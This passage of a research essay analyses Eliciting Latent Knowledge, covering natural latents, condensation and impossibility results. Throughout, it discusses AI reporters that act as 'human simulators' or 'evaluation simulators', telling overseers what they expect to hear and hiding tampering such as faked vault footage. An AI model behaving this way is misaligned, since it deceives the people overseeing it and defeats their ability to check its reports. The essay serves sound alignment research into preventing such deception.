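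Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner argued in a 2023 critique that the programme's theorems gave little direct support to several of its main claims, and that more than three years of work had produced no major experiment. Wentworth largely accepted the first point and admitted he had stated one claim too strongly. On experiments, he replied that he had run simple checks on small image networks and was trying to find the right answers quickly rather than produce a proof that would convince everyone. The newer theorems address the narrower question of when two models must share a concept.

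### Natural latents

A *latent* variable is one that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Wentworth and Lorell consider latents over two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. They call a latent *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: once we know the latent, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.
- *Redundancy*: we can work out the latent from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

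The temperature of a gas comes close to meeting these conditions. We can estimate it precisely from either of two well-separated regions, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing about the molecules in one region from those in the other.

A biased coin shows how the conditions depend on the amount of data. Suppose a coin lands heads either 80 per cent of the time or 20 per cent, and both kinds are equally likely. We toss it 25 times, then another 25. The first batch helps us predict the second only because it is evidence about which kind of coin we have, so the kind satisfies mediation exactly. How well it satisfies redundancy depends on how uncertain we still are about the kind after seeing one batch. We can measure this uncertainty as an *entropy*, which is 1 bit for an even chance and 0 for certainty. The entropy is 0.72 bits after a single toss and averages about 0.002 bits after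 25. The kind is therefore a good approximate natural latent over two batches of 25 tosses, but a poor one over two single tosses.

If the bias can be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, we can't recover its exact value, because a batch of 1,000 tosses determines the bias of a nearly fair coin only to within about 1.6 percentage points. We could round the bias to the nearest 10 points and usually recover the rounded value from either batch. But coins with biases of 46 and 54 per cent then have the same rounded value, and we can tell them apart using the first batch, so that batch still helps us predict the second even when we know the rounded value. Finer rounding separates these coins but makes the rounded value harder to recover. Wentworth and Lorell describe the bias of a die as an approximate natural latent over two batches of 500 rolls, but this trade-off suggests that the approximation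 is rougher than in the example with two kinds of coin.

An earlier post, *Natural Latents: The Math*, uses a weaker redundancy condition, which requires only that we can recover the latent without any one part. Leaving out one toss in 1,000 barely changes our estimate of the bias, so the bias qualifies as a natural latent over 1,000 single tosses. The exact number of heads doesn't qualify, because the tosses aren't independent given the total. Anyone who knows the total and has seen 999 tosses can deduce the last one. The error bounds for this version grow with the number of parts, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping the tosses into two large batches.

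### The translation theorem

Let h be a latent in the owner's model and z a latent in the predictor's. The theorem assumes that

1. both models assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂, and
2. X₁ and X₂ are independent given h in the owner's model, and independent given z in the predictor's.

Under these assumptions, h is guaranteed to be a function of z, whichever z the predictor uses, if and only if h also satisfies redundancy. That function is a direct translator for h. The predictor's z doesn't have to be natural or resemble a human concept.

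When the conditions hold exactly, the "if" half has a short proof:

1. By redundancy, we can compute h from either part, so h = f(X₁) = g(X₂) for some functions f and g.
2. Fix a value of z. X₁ and X₂ are now independent, so f(X₁) and g(X₂) are independent too.
3. These two quantities are always equal. Quantities that are always equal can be independent only if they have a single possible value.
4. Each value of z therefore allows only one value of h, which makes h a function of z.

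For the "only if" half, suppose the predictor uses X₁ itself as its latent z. This satisfies mediation trivially, since someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more from z. So h can be a function of z only if X₁ alone determines h, and the same argument applies to X₂. This condition is necessary for a guarantee that covers every possible predictor, but a particular predictor may still represent a concept that isn't natural.

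When the conditions hold only approximately, the theorem bounds how uncertain h can be once we know z:

H(h | z) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Here ε_med is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once we know z, and ε_red is the most uncertainty about h that remains when we know only one of X₁ and X₂. Suppose we know z and then observe X₁. At most ε_red of uncertainty about h remains. Observing X₁ reduces our uncertainty about h by at most ε_med through what it reveals about X₂, and by at most another ε_red through what it reveals about the part of h that X₂ leaves undetermined. Our uncertainty about h when we know only z is therefore at most ε_med + 2ε_red.

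With the two kinds of coin, any latent that makes the batches independent must leave at most about 0.004 bits of uncertainty about the kind. Wentworth and Lorell consider a harder case in which the bias z can take any value and h is whether heads or tails came up more often in the first 1,000 tosses. A second batch of 1,000 leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about h, nearly all of it from coins that are almost fair, so the bound is about 0.12 bits.

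Knowing the winner of the first batch doesn't make the two batches independent, but the "if" half of the theorem doesn't require that. Similarly, whether a gas is above 50°C is a function of its temperature, though a much cruder summary. This makes the theorem more useful for ELK, because a human concept doesn't have to explain everything that two parts of the world have in common.

The theorem also limits the indeterminacy that worried Quine. If h and z are both natural latents over the same parts, each is a function of the other. Suppose the sealed box with two coins has two counters that both show the number of heads. That number is a natural latent over the counters. "The first coin is heads" isn't, because neither counter reveals it when the total is one. Like Lewis's natural properties, natural latents give some interpretations a special status, but that status comes from correlations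 between parts of the world rather than from fundamental physics.

### Whether "diamond" and "theft" are natural latents

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are footage from two cameras watching the vault. As long as nobody interferes, either camera's footage is enough to tell whether the diamond is on the pedestal. If a thief fakes both feeds perfectly, neither is enough, so the diamond's real location no longer satisfies redundancy. Whether the cameras show a diamond still satisfies it, and a human simulator can report that too.

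The fake might leave a clue that people can't read, such as the missing flicker of the room's lamps. The predictor then forecasts footage without the flicker and the owner's model doesn't, so the two models disagree about the footage and the theorem's first assumption fails. The assumption also fails for any other clue that improves the predictor's forecasts but is missing from the owner's model. Applied to footage, the theorem guarantees a translation only for facts that the owner's model could infer from the footage, given enough time, and ARC's hard cases are mostly about other facts.

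We could choose different parts of the world. A thief who takes the diamond changes the weight on the pedestal, the contents of their pack and perhaps a shop's window display. "The diamond is gone" qualifies if each of two such traces reveals it. "Theft" may qualify too, although it doesn't make the traces independent, because who the thief was also affects several of them. But both models must include these parts and agree about them. A careful thief may also leave only one trace, and if tiny machines alter the result of every test, no part that people can examine contains a trace.

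The general kind "diamond" meets these conditions better than the location of one diamond does. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* gives the example of dogs, whose general properties are a natural latent between individual dogs. Similarly, we could learn from either of two collections of diamonds that diamonds are hard and made of carbon. A predictor that accounts for what both collections have in common must contain that information somewhere. It could therefore have a good counterpart to the word "diamond" even if we couldn't read from it whether there is a diamond in the vault.

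### Models that almost agree

No owner's model will agree exactly with a better predictor, so the theorem needs to hold even when the two disagree slightly. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust to Tiny Mixtures* considers two models whose predictions agree only approximately. One commenter on the post says its proof shows that latents can fail to match even when the predictions are extremely close on average. Another doubts that the example resembles two realistic agents trained on somewhat different data.

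The vault example shows why closeness on average isn't enough. Suppose the predictor's forecasts match the owner's except that they allow a one-in-a-million chance of faked footage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of the difference between two sets of forecasts, is then nearly zero, at most about 0.0000014 bits, even though only the predictor's forecasts allow for a fake.

The theorem's error bound has the same weakness because it is also an average. A theft with a one-in-a-million chance has an entropy of about 0.00002 bits. A guarantee that z leaves at most 0.004 bits of uncertainty about "theft" would therefore hold even if z contained no information about thefts. The owner can't dismiss such cases as rare, because her search procedure selects plans for their good footage and may end up selecting for these cases too.

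One response is to require that the latent stay natural however we weight several situations. *A Robust Natural Latent Over a Mixed Distribution* shows that such a latent must be natural in each situation. The diamond's location would therefore have to satisfy redundancy in the tampered scenes as well as the normal ones, but a good fake prevents this in the tampered scenes.

### Choosing the parts and computing the map

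Chan, Lang and Jenner also objected that the results depend on how we divide the world into parts. If we know that two particles are on the same side of a line, we can learn something about the position of one from the position of the other. But physicists also describe such a pair by the midpoint and the gap between the particles, and these two numbers may be independent.

Wentworth replied that the universe has a preferred division because causes act locally, so it would make little sense to use variables that each mix the states of several distant places. One of the critics answered that the midpoint of many particles mixes distant places and still seems a reasonable variable. The 2025 theorem avoids the dispute by assuming that the two agents agree on some division. This assumption is fair for footage, because the owner and the predictor have the same pixels, but less fair for the rest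 of the world.

A more serious objection for ELK is that the theory covers information but not computation. The critics give the example of a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, even though its output contains all the information in its input. Wentworth agreed completely and said this was his main research topic at the time.

The 2025 theorem still has this limitation. It can show that a correct answer exists and is unique, but a translator may still be too long to specify or too slow to run. The smaller of the two secret primes is a function of their product, however long it takes to compute, and "in the vault" is a function of the arbitrary code numbers, however long the table. Wentworth and Lorell claim only that translation is possible "in principle", and they say agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

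Another criticism was that the programme's earlier theorems described what remains relevant at an infinite distance. The speed of a rotating gear matters to someone standing next to it but not to anyone in another galaxy, so those theorems had little bearing on everyday concepts. Wentworth accepted this criticism too. Natural latents improve on the earlier theorems because their error terms apply to finite amounts of data.

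### Condensation

A world model has many concepts that apply to different things, so a single latent represents it poorly. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* describes when two models must divide their information into the same pieces. Gillen and Chiang explain it in *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* (2026). Each latent contributes to a certain set of observations. To score a model on some observations, we add up the information in every latent that contributes to any of them, counting shared information only once. The total can't be lower than the information in the observations.

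Suppose two photographs of the vault both show whether the light is on. The first also shows whether the door is open, and the second also shows whether a guard is present. The three facts are independent, and each carries one bit of information.

| How the model stores the facts | Bits for photo 1 | Bits for photo 2 | Bits for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three in one variable | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Photo 1, then whatever is new in photo 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
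| Light, door and guard separately | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Lowest possible score | 2 | 2 | 3 |

All three models compress the pair of photographs equally well, but only the third reaches the lowest score for every set of observations. Eisenstat proves that if two models reach the lowest score for every set, their concepts correspond. A "concept" here is a latent together with all the more general latents above it. For example, another model might replace "the door is open" with "either the door is open or the light is on, but not both" and score just as well. The new variable alone doesn't match the old one, but each contains the same information when combined with whether the light is on.

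To get a perfect score, we must be able to recover each latent from any single observation it contributes to, which is the redundancy condition again. Condensation therefore has the same difficulty with a fact that a thief has hidden from every camera. Gillen and Chiang show that the agreement between natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's result.

Condensation may do more to reduce the work of reading a predictor. *Condensation and Relevance* points out that a condensed model can answer typical questions from a small part of its information, whereas ordinary compression mixes all of it together. A translator for a condensed model therefore wouldn't need to read most of its variables. But the theorem describes models that are already well organized, and it doesn't show that gradient descent produces them.

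Real models won't reach perfect scores. In *Research Directions in Condensation*, Eisenstat describes conditions for an approximate version. If the latents affect sufficiently different sets of observations, they match one to one. Otherwise, a small group of latents in one model determines each latent in the other. For instance, two models of a random walk might divide it into intervals at different points, so each interval in one overlaps a few in the other. That would be enough for a direct translator, which can combine several of the predictor's variables to compute a human one.

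Eisenstat's main example of the approximate version uses sums of dice rolls, and he would like less artificial examples. He suspects that many natural cases, such as the colours at different points in a visual scene, won't meet even a relaxed form of his conditions. For example, the outline of a tree and the shape of one of its branches affect many of the same points, so the information in each is hard to separate. ARC's predictor has to forecast footage of scenes like these.

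## What the counterexamples imply about solvability

None of these theorems guarantees a translation for the facts the vault's owner most needs, but ELK could still be solvable. Showing that it is unsolvable would require an argument about every possible training strategy, and each of ARC's counterexamples defeats only one strategy or one family of strategies.

### From one failed strategy to all of them

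ARC's argument against a strategy has this form:

1. A strategy solves ELK in the worst case only if it produces an honest reporter for every predictor that training could produce.
2. Training could produce a predictor with a certain feature, such as a very long translation into human concepts.
3. Given that predictor, the strategy prefers the human simulator.
4. So the strategy doesn't solve ELK in the worst case.

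The argument is valid, but step 3 covers only one strategy. Penalizing long reporters fails when the predictor is very large, and penalizing slow ones fails when the training questions need only easy inference. Neither failure shows whether a strategy nobody has thought of yet would work. To conclude that no strategy works, we need the further premise that, for every strategy within the resource limit, training could produce a predictor for which that strategy selects a dishonest reporter.

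This premise allows each strategy to fail on a different predictor, so every predictor might still have some strategy that works on it. If developers could easily tell which kind of predictor they had, they could choose the strategy to match. But inspecting the predictor and then choosing is itself a strategy, so if it always worked, the premise would be false.

ARC hoped its game would end either with a strategy that works on paper or with a test case that defeats every strategy its researchers could think of and makes the task look impossible. In 2021 Christiano and colleagues thought nobody had found such a case. They first assumed that the core difficulty was finding any training objective that prefers the direct translator. After trying several, they were no longer sure there was a fundamental difficulty rather than many technical ones.

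Sometimes even step 3 is in doubt. Suppose developers question the reporter about many scenes and penalize inconsistent answers. Two scenes might have nearly identical actions and footage, but people can see the tampering in only one of them. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that scene is probably imitating people. The breaker replies that a bad reporter could learn to pass whatever consistency checks people can apply. The effort this takes might not grow with the predictor, so for a large enough predictor it would take less effort than translating. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight", and think some consistency check might give the translator a large advantage.

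### An impossibility theorem for indifferent training

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a result about a whole class of strategies. They describe the world with a *causal influence diagram*, which is a Bayes net with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and rewards. In their main example, an AI system uses a report of three measurements to answer questions about the weather. Sunshine affects the measurements but isn't one of them, so developers can't check an answer about sunshine directly. They can only reward answers that match their own best guess.

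The theorem uses these definitions:

- A *distributional shift* changes how some of the variables behave, as when a wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind".
- An agent is *robustly capable* on a set of shifts if it earns the highest possible expected reward under each of them.
- An agent is *honest* if it always gives the answer that is most probable according to its own model.
- An *evaluation simulator* gives the answer that the evaluator, meaning whoever or whatever grades the answers, would consider correct. ARC's human simulator is one example.

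Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. Suppose also that the training strategy is *indifferent* between robustly capable agents, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any agent that does perfectly in training. Then, by the theorem, the strategy may produce an evaluation simulator.

To prove this, Friedl and colleagues compare the goal of giving the most probable answer with the goal of agreeing with the evaluator. Both goals require the same behaviour during training, so an agent that always pursues agreement does perfectly there. A training strategy that is indifferent between the two goals may therefore produce this agent, which repeats the evaluator's mistakes outside training.

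The conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption of indifference. ARC's penalties on length and running time are meant to avoid indifference by giving training a reason to prefer one of two reporters with the same answers. The theorem doesn't cover a strategy that succeeds in this. Friedl and colleagues accordingly make a narrower claim than their paper's title suggests. They rule out only certainty of an honest agent, and only for strategies that use feedback and depend solely on the agent's behaviour.

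The theorem also doesn't depend on ontology mismatch. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent's model has the same variables as the real environment, and that every question clearly refers to one of them. They leave open what an honest answer would be if the question were about a variable missing from the agent's model. Ontology mismatch still matters because it can take away an advantage the direct translator would otherwise have over the human simulator. Without a mismatch, a penalty on length would look more promising, because the direct translator would only have to find the right variable and copy its value, while the human simulator would still need a model of people.

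A second theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. If the agent can learn to predict those mistakes, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator, because an honest agent would get less reward. Developers therefore can't solve this problem by preferring honest agents among those that perform perfectly, since no honest agent does. The theorem holds for almost all environments in which the agent's answer affects only its reward and different shifts call for different behaviour.

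But a robustly capable agent has to get the maximum reward, and real training can stop slightly short of it. Christiano and colleagues argue that if training favours the honest reporter and needs only 10,000 examples to find it, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 should be tolerable. They would also penalize an answer only if people are confident that another is better. They would train an AI critic to point out how a confident judgment might be wrong, so that people could decline to grade the doubtful cases.

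### Costly translation

Under ARC's rule, a translation that takes a lot of computation counts against a strategy. The question has an unambiguous answer that the predictor knows, and the strategy has to produce a reporter that gives that answer within the computation limit.

A single predictor that takes too much computation to translate does not defeat every strategy, though, because ARC lets the builder change how the predictor is designed and trained. If a predictor represents the diamond's location in a form that no reporter can read without heavy computation, the builder can try to train another that forecasts equally well and is easier to read. To defeat every strategy, the breaker would have to show that every practical way of training a good predictor risks the same problem.

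Training the predictor and reporter together might also reduce the compute needed for translation, since the reporter could reuse some of the predictor's machinery and its compute might stay small relative to the predictor's. But a human simulator could also reuse some of that machinery, because a predictor that forecasts footage of people has to model how they think and talk.

Suppose that, when trained separately, a translator takes 150 million bits and a human simulator takes 100 million. If sharing saves the translator 100 million bits, it needs only 50 million, fewer than the separately trained human simulator. But if sharing also saves the human simulator 90 million bits, it needs only 10 million, and a penalty on length still selects the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this kind of sharing makes the problem easier, and they expect to have to prevent some of it.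 Joint training could therefore reduce the number of bits needed for honest answers and still select the human simulator.

An efficient way to translate a predictor's knowledge into human concepts might not solve ELK either. The predictor might train a smaller model inside itself, for example to simulate the objects in a particular room, and that model would have its own variables. The reporter would have to translate those too, and might do it by training an inner reporter to answer as people would. In 2021 ARC didn't know whether ontology mismatch made up 50 per cent of the remaining difficulty or 5 per cent.

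### Ill-defined translation

When no single translation is correct, ARC doesn't count either of two conflicting answers as a failure, because neither is unambiguously wrong. But a crisp question can't have two correct translations that disagree about its answer. Suppose two translations fit everything people have checked but disagree about whether the diamond is in the room. Someone who understood what had happened would know which was right, so the other is a mistranslation. The developers still have to find out which one is wrong, which is the same problem as choosing between a direct translator and a human simulator.

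Ill-defined cases limit what any solution could tell people. The vault's owner might unknowingly ask a question that has no definite answer, as Newton could have done with "mass". ARC's rule doesn't penalize a reporter for answering such a question with a confident "yes", so a reporter could meet ARC's standard and still give the owner arbitrary answers that she would take for facts.

It would help if the reporter also flagged when a concept stopped applying. Alex Flint, an alignment researcher, argues that no automated method could learn where a concept stops applying from a limited set of easy examples.

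### Flint's argument

Flint's argument is about yes-or-no questions, such as "is the diamond in the vault?" It begins by supposing that somebody has automated the search for human concepts inside a predictor:

1. The question has a true answer in every case in some large set.
2. People can recognize an *easy set* of these cases and label them without error.
3. From these labels and a suitable predictor, the method finds a reporter that never says "yes" wrongly, though it may say "no" wrongly. The reporter also says "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.
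4. We can add the new "yes" cases to the easy set and repeat the process with another predictor. If we combine the reporters and answer "yes" whenever any of them does, we still never say "yes" wrongly.
5. However large the easy set becomes, there is a suitable predictor for extending it.
6. So the process can't stop until it answers every case correctly.

Flint thinks this result is too good to be true, because in strange enough cases people would have to extend their concepts, and how they should do so depends on what they value. He imagines an operation that turns a pet dog into its mirror image. Its organs work perfectly, but it starves because its body can't use any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond, by contrast, is as good as the original. To treat mirror-imaging as relevant to "is the dog healthy?" but not to "is the diamond in the vault?", the method would need information about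 what people want from dogs and diamonds, which the labels don't contain. Flint concludes that no automated method can offer both guarantees in step 3 from a limited set of easy cases, but he says he has no formal proof. He leaves open whether people could find the right concepts by studying the predictor themselves.

One commenter objects that the set in step 1 changes during the argument. It starts with only cases that have definite answers, but by the end it includes cases where the question's meaning is unsettled. If we keep the original set, the final reporter never has to decide how to extend a concept. Enlarging the set makes step 5 a much stronger assumption, which we have good reason to doubt before we reach the strange conclusion.

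Flint tells another commenter that anyone who doubts the process could go this far must reject one of three assumptions: that every case has a true answer, that each round adds at least one new case, or that the process is guaranteed never to give a false "yes". The commenter replies that not every case needs a true answer, because the reporter could say "ambiguous" when the question has none. The owner could then choose plans that leave the diamond unambiguously safe.

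Giving up the endless supply of new cases would also sacrifice little. A reporter that generalized from a thousand easy cases to a million unambiguous ones, then said "no" to anything stranger, would be extremely useful. Flint objects that even knowing when to stop requires knowing people's values, because moving or rotating a dog is harmless and mirror-imaging it isn't. But a reporter that is allowed to say "no" wrongly doesn't have to draw this distinction exactly. It can say "no" to any unfamiliar change it is unsure about, though the owner then loses some good plans.

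Step 4 is also fragile. If each round had a 1 per cent chance of adding a false "yes", the chance of getting through 100 rounds without one would be 37 per cent, and any false "yes" would become training data for later rounds. Flint suspects that a much weaker safety guarantee would still support his argument, but accumulating errors make that doubtful. Even without errors, each round might add only one case, and Flint acknowledges that he hasn't shown that the process reaches its end point.

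ELK also requires less than Flint's method is meant to achieve. An ELK reporter only has to report what its predictor knows, even if another predictor would know more. So a proof that Flint's method is impossible would not settle whether ELK is solvable.

### How much weight to give the cases

Even if the worst-case argument is correct, the counterexamples may be too unrealistic to matter. The best argument for this compares them to the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning method beats any other when we average over every pattern the data could follow. Machine learning works anyway because the real world is orderly, and training might produce the right translation by default for the same reason. This view gets some support from the probes that read Othello boards and those that found correct answers in models trained to give wrong ones. But we know that ordinary machine learning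 works because people have checked its results many times, and it is hard to build a similar record for honest answers about things that people can't check.

Christiano and colleagues describe a related hope that ELK will be a serious problem only for superintelligent systems, and that weaker systems that people can still oversee will help solve it first. For this to work, developers would have to recognize when their methods stop being reliable, and wait at that point.

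The opposite view is that these cases may be rare today but decisive as systems grow. If the translator gets longer as the predictor grows and the human simulator doesn't, a penalty could work on every system tested so far and fail on the next, with no change in the answers people can check. Rare plans also matter when developers search for good ones. If one plan in a million fools the cameras and the search compares 10 million plans, about ten will fool the cameras, and those ten may look best in the footage. The search doesn't make rare kinds of predictor more important in the same way, because developers select predictors for accurate forecasts. Whether rare predictors are a concern therefore depends on whether translation gets harder with scale, and there is little evidence about that from systems well above human ability.

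A pragmatist about knowledge could rule out some cases in principle. Demski describes pragmatism as roughly the view that knowledge is whatever the scientific community eventually agrees on. On this view, a predictor can't know things that lie beyond human science. The view is attractive because if no possible inquiry could reveal a supposed fact, it is unclear what anyone would be missing.

The word "eventually" weakens this reply. In ARC's example about transistors, people could discover the relevant facts with enough time, but gradient descent may find them with far less computation, so a pragmatist has no reason to exclude the case. The view excludes only cases that no inquiry could settle, such as a theft hidden by tiny machines that fake the result of every test, even though the thief still has the diamond. Demski thinks the question is which notion of knowledge matters for reducing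 the risks from AI, and a notion that excludes undetectable thefts seems a poor choice for that purpose.

Others may conclude that the problem is partly philosophical. ARC doesn't need a general definition of knowledge or of correct translation to reject strategies that fail in clear cases. But without such definitions, nobody can prove that a strategy always works or that no strategy could. Christiano and colleagues don't expect a formal definition of the problem until somebody has solved it.

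### ARC's estimates

In 2021, Christiano estimated about a 50 per cent chance of a worst-case solution and a 25 per cent chance of progress within a year that would qualitatively change the picture. His co-authors didn't all share these views. ARC as a whole was optimistic that it would make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards a clear understanding of why the problem is hard.

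The later figure of about 10 per cent, from *Returning to ARC*, is an estimate of the chance that ARC will reach its goals before superhuman AI arrives. A worst-case solution to ELK could exist even if ARC ran out of time to find it, so this figure is not directly comparable with the earlier, higher one.

ARC also hoped to use mechanistic explanations to detect tampering in the vault without needing a long translation, so its move towards them doesn't mean that ELK is unsolvable.
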